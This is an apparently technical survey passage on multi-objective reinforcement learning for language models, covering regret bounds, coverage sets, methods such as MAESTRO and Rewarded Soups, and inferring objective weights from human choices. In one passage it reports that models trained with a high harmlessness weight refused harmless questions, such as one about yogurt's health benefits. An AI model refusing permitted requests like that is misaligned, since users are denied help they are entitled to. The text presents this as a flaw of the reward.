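Operations researchers study the same problem under the name "predict, then optimise". A delivery company, for instance, predicts travel times and then plans the shortest route. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, argue that the company should judge predictions by the routes they lead to. Their SPO loss is the true cost of the resulting decision minus the true cost of the best decision. Replacing costs with rewards turns it into the regret defined here.

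A choice between two roads, with 20 data points, illustrates the difference between accurate predictions and good decisions. Ordinary least squares fits the travel times closely but puts the switch from one road to the other in the wrong place. The straight lines that minimise SPO loss fit the data very poorly, yet they lead to the right choice of road every time. *Smart Predict-and-Optimize for Hard Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) likewise finds that reducing prediction error does not necessarily reduce regret.

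SPO loss is hard to train on because it changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way to move the prediction. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore propose a convex upper bound, SPO+. In terms of objective weights, it equals V(2α̂ − α) + V(α) − 2α̂·J(π_α). For the estimates 0.50, 0.60 and 0.30, it is 0, 0.055 and 0.26, compared with regrets of 0, 0.015 and 0.14. It starts to rise at 0.561, slightly before the switching point, so it penalizes some estimates that are close to causing a switch. It also keeps rising long after regret has levelled off, and reaches 0.545 at an estimate of 0.95.

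Either loss is hard to use for objective weights because both require past examples of the true cost vector. The delivery company gets these examples when it finds out how long each road took, but developers who have to infer a user's weights never see the true α, even afterwards. Their position is closer to inverse optimisation, a separate literature mentioned by Elmachtoub and Grigas, in which the analyst sees only people's decisions and has to infer the objective behind them. Developers can still use the idea behind SPO loss to decide where precision matters. In the three-policy example, an estimate between 0.40 and 0.55 is good enough, because narrowing it further would not change the choice of policy.

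### When each prompt has its own switching point

The switching point can differ from prompt to prompt. In the lock-picking example, the full answer starts to score higher than the refusal when the weight on helpfulness reaches about 0.45. For a question about household chemicals, the switching point might be 0.7.

Suppose each prompt has two possible replies and a switching point s, spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts. The first reply scores 1 − s on helpfulness and 0 on the other objective, while the second scores 0 on helpfulness and s on the other. With weight a on helpfulness and 1 − a on the other objective, the first reply's weighted score is higher by a − s, so it is the better reply when a > s. If the true weight is 0.55 and the estimate is 0.65, the model gives the wrong reply only on the 10% of prompts with s between 0.55 and 0.65. Each mistake loses 0.05 on average, so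 the average regret over all prompts is 0.005. If the estimate is 0.60, the model is wrong on 5% of prompts and loses 0.025 on average for each, so the regret is 0.00125.

Halving the error has quartered the regret, without any KL penalty. There are half as many mistakes, and each costs half as much.

Hu and colleagues give a similar example, in which an error of θ causes a regret of θ²/2. They also give a general theorem based on how often the best decision beats the runner-up by only a small margin. Suppose the share of cases with a margin below δ is at most proportional to δ^k. Then, under a condition on how reliable the estimates are, regret shrinks like the error to the power 1 + k. The margin assumption always holds with k = 0, which gives the linear bound again. Evenly spread switching points give k = 1 and a quadratic loss. If every margin is above some fixed amount, k can be arbitrarily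 large, which corresponds to the flat stretch around the true weight in the three-policy example.

How quickly regret falls for a language model therefore depends on how its prompts' switching points are distributed. If most prompts switch at nearly the same weight, average regret has one large jump, as in the three-policy example.

Hu and colleagues also use their theorem to question the advice to fit estimates directly to decisions. They simulated their example 500 times at each of a range of sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. When they estimated the coefficients first and then optimised, regret fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. When they instead chose the estimate whose decisions performed best on the data, regret fell more slowly, at about n^(−2/3). Decisions carry less information than the coefficients do, so the second method cannot distinguish between two estimates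 that lead to the same decisions on all the data.

This advantage depends on having the right form of model. In a second experiment, with routes through a 5 × 5 grid, estimating first did better than SPO+ when the model could represent the true costs or was flexible, but worse when the model was linear and too simple. By analogy, estimating the weights accurately should be a good strategy if users combine objectives as a weighted sum. If they don't, there are no correct weights to find, and weights chosen for the decisions they produce could serve users better.

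### With a KL penalty, the loss is quadratic

A KL penalty removes the jumps, because the best policy now changes smoothly with the weights. In the derivation of the closed-form optimum π_α, any other policy's penalised value came out lower by β times its divergence from π_α, so training with the wrong weights loses exactly

regret = β KL(π_α̂ ‖ π_α),

averaged over prompts. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, states the same identity for tasks with many steps, where the divergence adds up along the trajectory.

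To derive a bound, we start with a single prompt. Using the wrong weights α̂ instead of the true weights α adds f(y) = (α̂ − α)·r(y) to the score of each response y, where r(y) is the vector of rewards for y.

1. The policy trained on the wrong weights is π_α̂ ∝ π_α exp(f/β).
2. Introduce the error gradually, with π_t ∝ π_α exp(tf/β) and t rising from 0 to 1. Differentiating shows that KL(π_t ‖ π_α) grows at the rate t Var_t(f)/β², where Var_t(f) is the variance of f when π_t chooses the response.
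3. If the largest and smallest values of f differ by R, its variance is at most R²/4. Adding up the growth from t = 0 to t = 1 gives a divergence of at most R²/(8β²).
4. Each reward lies between 0 and B, so R is at most B‖α − α̂‖₁.

Multiplying by β gives

regret ≤ B²‖α − α̂‖₁² / (8β).

Halving the weight error divides this bound by four.

For example, suppose a prompt has two responses with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reference model is equally likely to give either, and β = 0.5. If the true first weight is 0.6, the best policy gives the first response 59.9% of the time. An estimate of 0.7 raises that to 69.0%, and the regret is about 0.0090, just under the bound of 0.01. An estimate of 0.65 raises it to 64.6%, with a regret of about 0.0023 against a bound of 0.0025. The linear bounds for these two estimates are 0.2 and 0.1.

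The bound covers the worst case of conflict between the objectives. With two objectives and a small error e in the first weight, regret is approximately e² Var(r_1 − r_2)/(2β), where the variance is over the responses of the true best policy. If one response is better than another by the same amount on both objectives, r_1 − r_2 is the same for both responses, and the weight error doesn't affect the choice between them. The error causes regret only when r_1 − r_2 varies across responses. Liu's formula for the exact loss with a large sample has a similar form, with a variance divided by 2β, but the error there comes from not knowing how actions affect the environment.

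The two objectives conflict strongly on the lock-picking prompt, where the full answer gains 6 points of helpfulness and loses 5 of harmlessness. With β = 2, equal true weights and an estimated helpfulness weight of 0.8, the model gives the full answer 87% of the time when it should do so 56% of the time. The regret is about 0.44 on the ten-point scale. The quadratic bound on this regret is 2.25, or 0.68 if R is calculated from these two responses instead of from B.

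The closest published result for RLHF is in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024). They show that an error in the learned reward lowers the KL-regularized objective by at most 1/β times the squared error, averaged over responses from a policy between the true and estimated optimum. Substituting a weight error for the reward error gives B²‖α − α̂‖₁²/(4β), which is the same bound with a constant twice as large.

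Earlier analyses of how much data RLHF needs used a linear bound that ignored the curvature the penalty creates, which gave an estimate on the order of 1/ε² samples for a loss of ε. Zhao and colleagues reduce this to the order of 1/ε for small enough ε, and prove that no algorithm can improve on that rate in general. If quadrupling the data halves the error in an estimate, it halves a loss that is linear in the error but quarters one that is quadratic.

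### What the quadratic bound hides

The quadratic bound has β in the denominator, so it becomes useless as the penalty gets weaker. The table keeps the same two responses and the true weight of 0.6 and adds an estimate of 0.4, which is on the wrong side of the switching point at 0.5.

| β | Estimate 0.7: regret | Estimate 0.7: quadratic bound | Estimate 0.4: regret | Estimate 0.4: quadratic bound |
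|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.152 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.193 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.50 | 0.200 | 2.00 |

The linear bound is 0.2 for the estimate of 0.7 and 0.4 for the estimate of 0.4, whatever β is. As β shrinks, the two regrets approach their no-penalty values, which are zero on the right side of the switching point and 0.2 on the wrong side. The quadratic bound also changes as β shrinks, growing without limit in both cases.

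The two bounds are equal when ‖α − α̂‖₁ = 8β/B, and the quadratic one is tighter for smaller errors. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, it is tighter until each of two weights is off by 0.4, which covers most plausible mistakes. With rewards from 0 to 10 and the same β, it is tighter only until each weight is off by 0.04. Liu finds the same division for the amount of data needed. The loss is quadratic once the error in estimated values falls below β, and before that it shrinks more slowly, at a linear rate. Liu also points out that developers who use the penalty only to get a good unpenalised policy have to make β so small that they lose the faster quadratic rate.

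A drawback of a strong penalty is that regret then also includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model. At β = 0.5, the policy trained with the estimate of 0.7 has a higher weighted reward under the true weights than the policy trained with the true weight (0.538 compared with 0.520). Its regret is positive only because its penalty is larger by 0.027. A user who cares about the responses and not about how far the model has moved is better off with the policy trained on the wrong weight.

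Low regret can also mean that training has achieved very little. With a strong enough penalty, every choice of weights looks nearly optimal because every choice produces nearly the same model. In the same example, the untrained reference model has a regret of 0.0099, hardly worse than the policy trained with 0.7. Liu proves more generally that, in tasks with many steps, the reference model's loss is at most a constant divided by β. For a single response, the calculation above gives the bound B²/(8β).

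*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* avoids this by leaving out the penalty and measuring only how far the trained model's expected reward falls short of that of the best available response. The paper recommends a larger penalty as a precaution when developers must build weights into a model and the objectives may change.

The two-response example supports that advice only for errors that cross a switching point. With an estimate of 0.4, raising β from nearly zero to 0.5 reduces the shortfall in weighted reward from 0.2 to 0.12, because the reference model still gives the better response half the time and the penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. With an estimate of 0.7, the same change increases the shortfall from zero to 0.06. Whether a stronger penalty is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely the estimate is to be on the wrong side of the switching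 point.

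## Training before the weights are supplied

If users state their weights only after training, developers have two options. They can train a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every weight vector a user might state, as in the public transport example. Or they can train a single policy that takes the weights as part of its input.

A coverage set can leave out most of the policies that are best for some weights. In the earlier example with open, even and guarded policies, open and even tie at a helpfulness weight of 0.571, so each of the infinitely many random mixtures of the two is also best at that weight. The original three policies are still enough for every user. Hayes and colleagues likewise note that the set of policies that maximise some weighted sum is often infinite, while a coverage set for weighted sums can be much smaller. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*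 (2019) extends the definition of a coverage set to any family of functions that combine objectives, and warns that the smallest such set is hard to find.

### How many policies are enough

Suppose developers will accept a regret of ε. With two objectives, they can divide the range of possible weights into n equal intervals, train one policy at the centre of each, and give every user the policy with the nearest weights. Each of the two weights is then off by at most 1/(2n), so ‖α − α̂‖₁ is at most 1/n. The linear regret bound becomes B/n, so developers need n = B/ε policies. The quadratic bound, which requires a KL penalty, becomes B²/(8βn²), so they need n = B/√(8βε). With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, that is 100 policies under the first bound and 12 under the second.

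With m objectives, the weight vectors fill a region of m − 1 dimensions, so the counts are on the order of (B/ε)^(m−1) and (B/√(βε))^(m−1). For five objectives, raising the two-objective counts to the fourth power gives rough estimates of 100 million and about 20,000 policies, respectively.

These counts are upper bounds, often very loose ones. Neighbouring weights can share a best policy, as in the three-policy example, where three policies give every user zero regret. Spacing the training weights evenly is also wasteful. Developers can instead place them where they matter most, and give each user the policy in the set that is best for her, even if another was trained on weights closer to hers.

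The shape of V, the highest of the policies' value lines at each weight, shows how much this saves. Take an interval of length h, and suppose that the lines of the policies that are best at its two ends differ in slope by s. Inside the interval, the better of these two policies is never more than hs/4 below V. The slopes all lie between −B and B, so the differences s add up to at most 2B over all the intervals, and the lengths add up to 1. If every interval is as long as hs/4 = ε allows, at most √(B/(2ε)) of them fit, plus a shorter one at the end. For B = 1 and ε = 0.01 that makes eight intervals, so nine policies are enough, even with no KL penalty. (The argument lets policies randomise.)

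Developers don't know V in advance, but they can find good training weights as they go. In the three-policy example, they might start at the two extremes, which gives them the policies guarded and open. These tie at a weight of 0.467, where each is worth 0.527. Training at that weight produces the third policy, even, which is worth 0.6 there. The best policy in the set now changes at 0.375 and 0.571, and training at those two weights finds nothing better. Because V is convex, nothing better can exist between the weights already tried, so five training runs are enough to find a complete coverage set and confirm that it is complete. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (2023) proves that an algorithm that trains at such "corner weights" ends after finitely many steps with a set whose regret is at most ε for every weight vector.

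With a KL penalty, the best policy generally changes whenever the weights do, so a finite set of policies usually can't include the best one for every choice of weights. The product rule makes it unnecessary to store a large set, but it requires running all m single-objective models for every token.

Users who don't combine objectives as a weighted sum need a wider choice of policies. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives examples with two objectives and deterministic policies in which the number of Pareto-optimal outcomes grows exponentially with the number of states. A set of policies that approximates these outcomes can still be small. If there are m objectives and rewards lie between 1 and K, at most ⌈ln K / ln(1 + ε)⌉^m policies are needed to come within a factor of 1 + ε of every achievable outcome on every objective. For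 K = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 625 policies for two objectives and nearly 10 million for five.

### The price in data

An agent that has to learn how its environment works also needs more data if it must be ready for any weights. Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, measure how much more. Their example is a self-driving car whose passengers disagree about comfort and speed. The environment has S states and A actions, and each episode lasts H steps. The agent knows the m reward functions but not which state will follow an action. As before, fixed weights would reduce the problem to learning from one reward.

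In their first setting, a new passenger states her weights at the start of each episode, and the sequence of weights may be as awkward as possible. Regret compares the agent with the best policy for each passenger in turn. Over K episodes, their algorithm's total regret is at most of the order of

√(min{m, S} · H²SAK),

ignoring logarithms, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on this order. (They write d for the number of objectives.) With one objective the factor min{m, S} is 1, so five objectives multiply the bound by √5, or about 2.2. Methods designed for a single objective can do far worse here, with regret that grows in proportion to K.

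In their second setting, preference-free exploration, the agent explores without any weights. It must then produce a policy with regret at most ε for whatever weights it is given, without collecting new data. About min{m, S} · H³SA/ε² episodes are enough, and any algorithm needs at least about min{m, S} · H²SA/ε². The paper leaves closing this factor-of-H gap as an open problem.

The exploration algorithm sets every weight to zero and rewards the agent only for actions it has seldom tried, so the agent gathers data where it has the least. Once a user states her weights, the algorithm uses its estimated transition probabilities to plan.

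The factor of m comes from covering the weights with a fine grid, as in the policy count above. The agent's estimates must be good at every grid point at once, and the number of grid points is exponential in m. But the chance of a large error falls exponentially with the amount of data, so the data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points, and so only in proportion to m. Five objectives need about five times as many episodes as one, even where a grid of ready-made policies would contain millions. The factor stops growing at S because an agent that has estimated all S transition probabilities well enough for each action can handle any reward function.

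*Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026), however, derives a newer bound that grows only logarithmically with m. It assumes that the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state without first reaching that state. This assumption doesn't obviously explain the gap between the linear and logarithmic bounds, since the factor of m seems to reflect how precisely the agent must know the transitions rather than how hard the states are to reach. The linear factor therefore looks less settled than a matching lower bound would suggest. For a handful of objectives the difference hardly matters, because the newer bound requires about a million times H³/ε² samples for each state and action, before logarithmic factors.

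Neither result applies directly to language models, where the transitions are already known because each new token is appended to the text. The open questions there are whether developers can afford the training and whether one model can learn to behave well under every weighting.

### One model per weighting, per objective, or for everyone

*Which Preferences to Train On?* traces the idea of giving the learner the weights as an input to work from 2011. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, made it work with a single deep network. The network takes the current state and the weights, and estimates the future reward on each objective separately. The algorithm also stores the rewards separately during training, so it can reuse experience gathered under one weighting to learn about others.

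Some later researchers returned to training several policies, arguing that a conditioned network scales poorly with the number of states and objectives. Language models have an advantage here because a model that follows instructions can already adjust its behaviour to some extent in response to a stated preference.

Developers of language models have tried three approaches. The most direct is to do a separate reinforcement learning run for each weight vector. This requires no assumptions beyond the reward models, but it covers only the weight vectors that developers chose in advance.

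Training one expert per objective and combining the experts later takes less compute. Multi-objective decoding combines them with the product rule. *Rewarded Soups* instead averages their parameters in proportion to the user's weights. This requires experts with the same architecture and starting point, and it assumes that averaging parameters gives roughly the right average of behaviour. *Bone Soups* trains each expert on an uneven mixture of objectives and corrects for the imbalance when merging. The result can depend heavily on the mixture. *Which Preferences to Train On?* found that the range of trade-offs collapsed at a setting that *Bone Soups* recommends.

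The remaining approach is to train one model that takes the user's preferences as an input. *Rewards-in-Context* puts target scores in the prompt and uses supervised fine-tuning, so developers must know the range of each reward. *Panacea* puts the weights into small adapter layers. MAESTRO, which Lee, Cho and Park introduce in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, writes the weights into the prompt as percentages. The table gives the training resources that paper reports for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests.

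| Method | What developers train | What sets the trade-off at use | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | Eleven policies, one per weighting | Choice of policy | 101.94 |
| Rewarded Soups | One expert per objective | Averaged parameters | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | One expert per lopsided mixture | Averaged parameters, with a correction | At least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | One model | Target scores in the prompt | 20.12 |
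| Panacea | One model | Weights in the adapter layers | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | One model | Percentages in the prompt | 8.95 |

Total reinforcement learning time depends mostly on the number of runs. The eleven separate policies and the two experts took about 9.3 hours each, and MAESTRO needed one run of about that length. MAESTRO would therefore save less time over separate runs if developers wanted only two or three weightings, and more if they wanted a hundred.

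### How MAESTRO chooses which weights to practise on

A model that takes the weights as input must be trained on many different weightings, and developers have to decide how often to use each one. Earlier methods fixed these frequencies before training and optimised the average weighted reward, which can rise even when results get worse for a minority of weightings. For example, if a change in the policy raises the weighted reward by 0.2 for 90% of weightings and lowers it by 0.2 for the other 10%, the average rises by 0.16, so training favours the change.

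MAESTRO adjusts the frequencies during training. It draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over non-negative numbers that sum to one. The distribution has one parameter per objective. When all the parameters equal 1, every weighting is equally likely; larger equal values favour balanced weights, and smaller ones favour the extremes. Training starts with every parameter at 1 and repeats these steps:

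1. Draw eight prompts, each with its own weights, and let the model answer them.
2. Score the answers, and estimate how the average weighted score would change if each Dirichlet parameter rose.
3. Multiply each parameter by a factor that moves the distribution towards weights with low scores.
4. Draw 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, and update the model by PPO on the weighted sum of rewards.

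The second step compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers in the batch, so a reward with larger numbers doesn't dominate. The fourth step uses the raw rewards. The method trains on a distribution of weightings because the single worst weighting can change abruptly during training.

Low scores are an imperfect guide to where the model needs practice. In the three-policy example, the best achievable value is 0.9 at either extreme and 0.6 in the middle. A model that already achieved these values would still score lowest in the middle, so MAESTRO would keep training it there. Regret would be a better guide, but measuring it requires the best achievable value at each weighting, which is unknown during training. The paper reports that scores were much lower near the centre than at the extremes and takes this as a sign that training focused on real conflicts, but the same pattern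 would appear if the model had nothing left to learn near the centre.

### What the experiments show

Lee, Cho and Park trained LLaMA-2-7B on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, with harmlessness, helpfulness and humour as objectives, and on summarising Reddit posts, with summary quality and faithfulness to the post as objectives. They tested each pair of objectives at eleven weightings. The next table shows the average weighted reward across these weightings and the lowest reward at any weighting, both as means over five training seeds.

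| Method | BeaverTails, harmless and helpful | BeaverTails, humorous and helpful | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.976 / 0.293 | 0.995 / 0.349 | 0.329 / −0.274 |
| Bone Soups | 1.124 / 0.407 | 1.232 / 0.665 | 0.645 / −0.184 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.828 / 0.024 | 0.901 / −0.049 | 0.331 / −0.244 |
| Panacea | 0.766 / 0.315 | 0.766 / 0.196 | 0.670 / −0.618 |
| MAESTRO | 1.320 / 0.760 | 1.505 / 1.084 | 0.604 / −0.282 |

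MAESTRO is clearly ahead on BeaverTails, especially for the worst-served weighting. On summaries, it comes third on average and fourth for the worst-served weighting. The paper also plots the reward vectors from all eleven weightings as a *front* and measures the area it encloses. MAESTRO has the largest area for summaries too, but its lead (1.478 against 1.470 for Bone Soups) is far smaller than the variation between seeds.

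According to the paper, the result is weaker because the two summary rewards barely conflict. They rank a pair of responses the same way 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 26% for harmlessness and helpfulness. If a response that is good under one weighting is also good under the others, adapting to the weights gains little.

Choosing the practice weights adaptively seems to explain only part of the good results. Lee, Cho and Park repeated the HH-RLHF training with three fixed distributions. The one that favoured balanced weights was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness, where MAESTRO's advantage was modest, but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where MAESTRO's advantage was much larger. Adaptive choice therefore helps most when developers don't know in advance which distribution suits their objectives.

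The model's ability to follow weights also seems to generalise to new objectives. After training on harmlessness and helpfulness, it could trade humour against helpfulness when only the instructions in the prompt changed. Training on humour and helpfulness likewise let it trade harmlessness against helpfulness. Its responses covered four to five times the range of the base model's responses to the same instructions.

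A faulty reward affected every method the researchers tested. On HH-RLHF, the models refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, when harmlessness had a high weight. The harmlessness reward was high for these refusals, but a separate reward model that the researchers had not used in training penalised them.

### Can one model serve every weighting?

MAESTRO's guarantee depends on *ε-realisability*, the condition that a single setting of the model's parameters comes within ε of the best achievable weighted reward for every weight vector. The paper proves that if such a setting exists, it is also within ε of the best possible worst-case result, whichever set of weight distributions defines the worst case.

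The guarantee holds because no other setting can beat this one by more than ε at any given weights, so none can beat it by more than ε on any average over weights, or on the lowest of several averages. It doesn't show that a 7-billion-parameter model meets the condition, or that training finds the right setting. The paper calls its rule for updating the Dirichlet parameters a heuristic. The converse of the result does not hold, since a model with the best worst-case score may be far from optimal at other weights.

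Training a separate model for each weighting could give some idea of ε, since the shared model's largest shortfall against these models is a lower bound on ε. The paper plots such runs and reports that MAESTRO matches or exceeds them, but leaves them out of its numerical comparison. In principle, a model trained for one weighting should do at least as well on that weighting as a shared model. Where MAESTRO does better, the separate run must have stopped short of its optimum, so comparing the two doesn't measure how much performance is lost by sharing a model.

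Sharing a model also changes the effect of the KL penalty. A model that ignored its weights entirely would, on average, see each of m objectives with a weight of 1/m. To let each reward move the model as far as it moves a single-objective expert, developers would have to divide β by m. Halving β for two objectives did improve the front in the paper's tests, which suggests that the model had only partly learned to use the weights. (Those runs also let the model move further from the reference in another way, so the penalty may not explain all of the gain.)

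### Why fixing a weighting early can lose value

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans asks whether developers should build a weighting into the model at all. His theorem about the disadvantage of doing so, mentioned earlier, applies to one prompt with finitely many possible responses. As the KL penalty shrinks, a model trained on one weighting puts nearly all its probability on the best response for those weights. Users whose weights favour a different response would do better with a system that selects a response after receiving their weights.

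In the lock-picking example, a model trained with equal weights and a very small penalty always gives the full answer. For a user whose harmlessness weight is 0.8, that answer is worth 4.8 on the ten-point scale and a refusal is worth 7.6. If 30% of users have these weights and the rest weight the objectives equally, the average loss across all users is 0.84 points.

Choosing the best response after seeing the weights can never be worse than choosing beforehand, so the theorem's contribution is to show when it is strictly better. The theorem assumes that selection takes no time or compute and always finds the best response. In practice, a system would sample several responses and score them. If the untrained model gives the right kind of response once in a hundred samples, 100 samples have a 63% chance of including one, and 300 have a 95% chance. Gans accepts that training on one weighting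 can be the better choice when a system has time for only a few samples. The theorem isn't an argument against MAESTRO, since a model that reads the weights from the prompt isn't fixed to any one weighting.

Gans also makes a more general argument about models that predict whether something is true, such as whether a response is acceptable. Developers can train the model to report honest probabilities and then apply a threshold, or they can make one kind of error count more during training. With unlimited data and capacity, both would lead to the same decisions. But when these are limited, under Gans's assumptions, weighting the errors reduces the benefit of learning fine distinctions, so the model's probabilities bunch closer to the average.

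Suppose showing an unacceptable response incurs a loss of 7 and withholding an acceptable one incurs a loss of 3, so the system should show a response only if it is at least 70% likely to be acceptable. A well-trained model sorts responses into two equal groups, with a 20% chance of being acceptable in one and 80% in the other. Showing only the second group gives an average loss of 1.0 per response. If weighted training makes the model separate responses less well, so that the chances are 35% and 65%, neither group reaches the threshold. The system then withholds everything, for an average loss of 1.5, and changing the threshold can't restore the missing information.

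This result requires a yes-or-no outcome, models that can be ranked from less to more informative, and a training loss in which the extra weight makes information less valuable. For the usual way of weighting the two kinds of error, the last condition holds only if neither weight is above 1, and Gans notes that common scalings break this rule.

### When users apply their preferences badly

Gans also argues that building preferences into the model can be better, because using detailed probabilities takes effort and people may ignore them or use them badly. He cites a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists overrode confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgements, even though they knew the predictions were well calibrated. Radiologists using the AI did so poorly that the researchers recommended leaving many cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

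In his model, the attention needed to use a prediction is proportional to the information it carries. Users can use the prediction or ignore it, but they can't easily simplify it themselves. If they would use either a detailed or a simplified prediction, preference-weighted training is better when the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses. It can also be better when users would ignore the detailed version. The argument weakens if developers can train for honest probabilities and then show a simpler version, such as three risk bands.

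Objective weights raise a similar problem, because a user may set a slider to something other than the weights she would endorse on reflection. The quadratic loss under a KL penalty gives a rough test of whether the slider is worth having. For small errors, fixing the weights at the users' average produces a loss proportional to the variance of their true weights, while the slider produces a loss proportional to the average squared error in their settings. The constant of proportionality is about the same in both cases if the objectives conflict to a similar degree for everyone. If true weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 and settings are typically off by 0.15, the slider's loss is about 2.25 times that of the fixed weighting.

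Developers can combine the two by treating each user's slider setting as noisy evidence about the true weights. If the errors in the settings are random and unrelated to the true weights, developers do best with these numbers by starting from the average and moving 31% of the way towards each user's setting, which loses 31% less than the fixed weighting.

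## Estimating weights from human choices

A person who sets a slider states her weights directly, even if she chooses the setting badly. Without a slider setting, developers have to infer the weights from what people do, which requires a model of how a person's weights affect her behaviour. She might say which quality decided a comparison, choose between two responses without giving a reason, or do the task herself. Weights are *identifiable* from one kind of evidence if an unlimited amount of it would determine them, and some of these kinds of evidence do not meet that condition.

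### Which objective people mention

Xiong and Singh say that people find overall judgements hard, and that it is easier to say which of two essays is clearer than which is better. In their set-up, a person sees two responses, names the objective on which the responses differ most, and says which response is better on that objective. Let g_i be the size of the reward gap between the responses on objective i. The probability that she names objective i is proportional to exp(α_i g_i), so she tends to name objectives that matter to her (large α_i) and on which the responses differ a lot (large g_i).

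With two objectives, the odds of naming the first are exp(α_1 g_1 − α_2 g_2) to 1. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and both gaps are 1, the odds are e^0.6 to 1, and people name the first objective 64.6% of the time, not 80%. If the weights stay the same but the second gap is 4, people name each objective half the time. Developers therefore have to correct for the gaps before they can estimate an objective's weight from how often people name it.

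Maximum likelihood makes this correction by finding the weights that make the observed reports most probable. When both gaps are 1, the estimate of α_1 is a half plus half the logarithm of the observed odds, so 646 mentions in 1,000 reports give 0.80. (The formula that Xiong and Singh print adds up the probabilities of the reports, not their logarithms, which is presumably a slip. Taken literally, it would give the first objective all the weight in this example.)

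Each report carries information p(1 − p)(g_1 + g_2)² about α_1, where p is the chance of naming the first objective. After n reports, the standard error of the estimate of α_1 is 1/√(n p(1 − p)(g_1 + g_2)²). The weights are fixed at 0.8 and 0.2 throughout the table.

| Gap on objective 1 | Gap on objective 2 | How often people name objective 1 | Standard error of α̂_1 after 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
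| 0.1 | 0.1 | 51.5% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 64.6% | 0.033 |
| 4 | 4 | 91.7% | 0.014 |
| 10 | 10 | 99.8% | 0.032 |
| 2 | 8 | 50.0% | 0.006 |

When the gaps are 0.1, a thousand reports are almost useless for estimating α_1. Raising α_1 from 0 to 1 would raise the naming rate only from 47.5% to 52.5%, and a thousand reports measure that rate with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The resulting estimate of α_1 has a standard error of about 0.32, while a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29. Matching the precision of the second row would take about 92,000 reports. Small gaps are a practical problem because two samples from the same model are often alike. Xiong and Singh's convergence theorem excludes small gaps by assuming a minimum average gap γ on every objective.

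Very large gaps can also be a problem, because at gaps of 10 people name the first objective almost every time, and they would do the same if its weight were 0.9. The most informative pairs have large gaps that nearly cancel once weighted, as in the last row. Thirty-seven reports on such pairs give as much information about the weights as a thousand reports on pairs with gaps of 1.

The gaps come from learned reward models, so errors in the rewards cause errors in the estimated weights. If the reward model estimates the first gap as 1.2 when it is 1, the same 64.6% gives a weight estimate of 0.73, and collecting more reports will not correct it.

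### Overall comparisons

Most preference data records only which response people chose. The Bradley-Terry model, applied to the weighted reward, gives the probability of choosing response A over response B as σ(α·Δr), where α is the vector of weights, Δr lists A's reward minus B's on each objective, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If developers know the rewards, they can estimate the weights by ordinary logistic regression, with one coefficient per objective.

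*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) describes a process that could underlie such a model. People have a true utility for each option but no direct access to it. When choosing between two options, they compare the utilities with random noise added to each. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly logistic.

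When two objectives conflict, this model matches the previous one, because the probability of choosing the more helpful response over the more harmless one equals the probability of naming helpfulness as the deciding objective. The models differ when one response is better on both objectives. If response A is ahead by 1 on each, the weighted gap is 1 whatever the weights are, and people choose A 73.1% of the time. Their choices then provide no information about the weights, but their stated reasons still would.

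Correlated rewards produce a milder version of the same problem. The information in one choice is p(1 − p)(Δr_1 − Δr_2)², where p is now the chance of choosing A. If A is ahead by 1 on the first objective and by 0.8 on the second, a thousand choices leave a standard error of 0.35 on α_1. The weights can barely be estimated from a dataset full of such pairs, yet a model with badly wrong weights would predict choices on similar pairs very well. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore a poor test of the weights. The weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are easier to estimate because the two objectives often conflict, as they did on BeaverTails.

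These calculations assume that a given weighted gap always has the same effect on choices, but some people choose more consistently than others. Let κ measure consistency, so that the probability becomes σ(κ α·Δr). The regression then estimates only the products κα_i. Coefficients of 1.6 and 0.4 could come from weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with κ = 2. Because the weights sum to 1, dividing each coefficient by the sum of the coefficients recovers them.

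This works only if the comparisons are varied enough to determine both coefficients. Suppose every pair has gaps of 1 and −1. A user with a first weight of 0.8 and κ = 0.5 chooses the first response 57.4% of the time, and so does a user with a first weight of 0.65 and κ = 1. Adding pairs in which one response is ahead by 1 on both objectives would distinguish the two users, since the first would choose the better response 62.2% of the time and the second 73.1%. Choices on these added pairs depend on κ but not on the weights, so they would not help estimate the weights if developers already knew κ.

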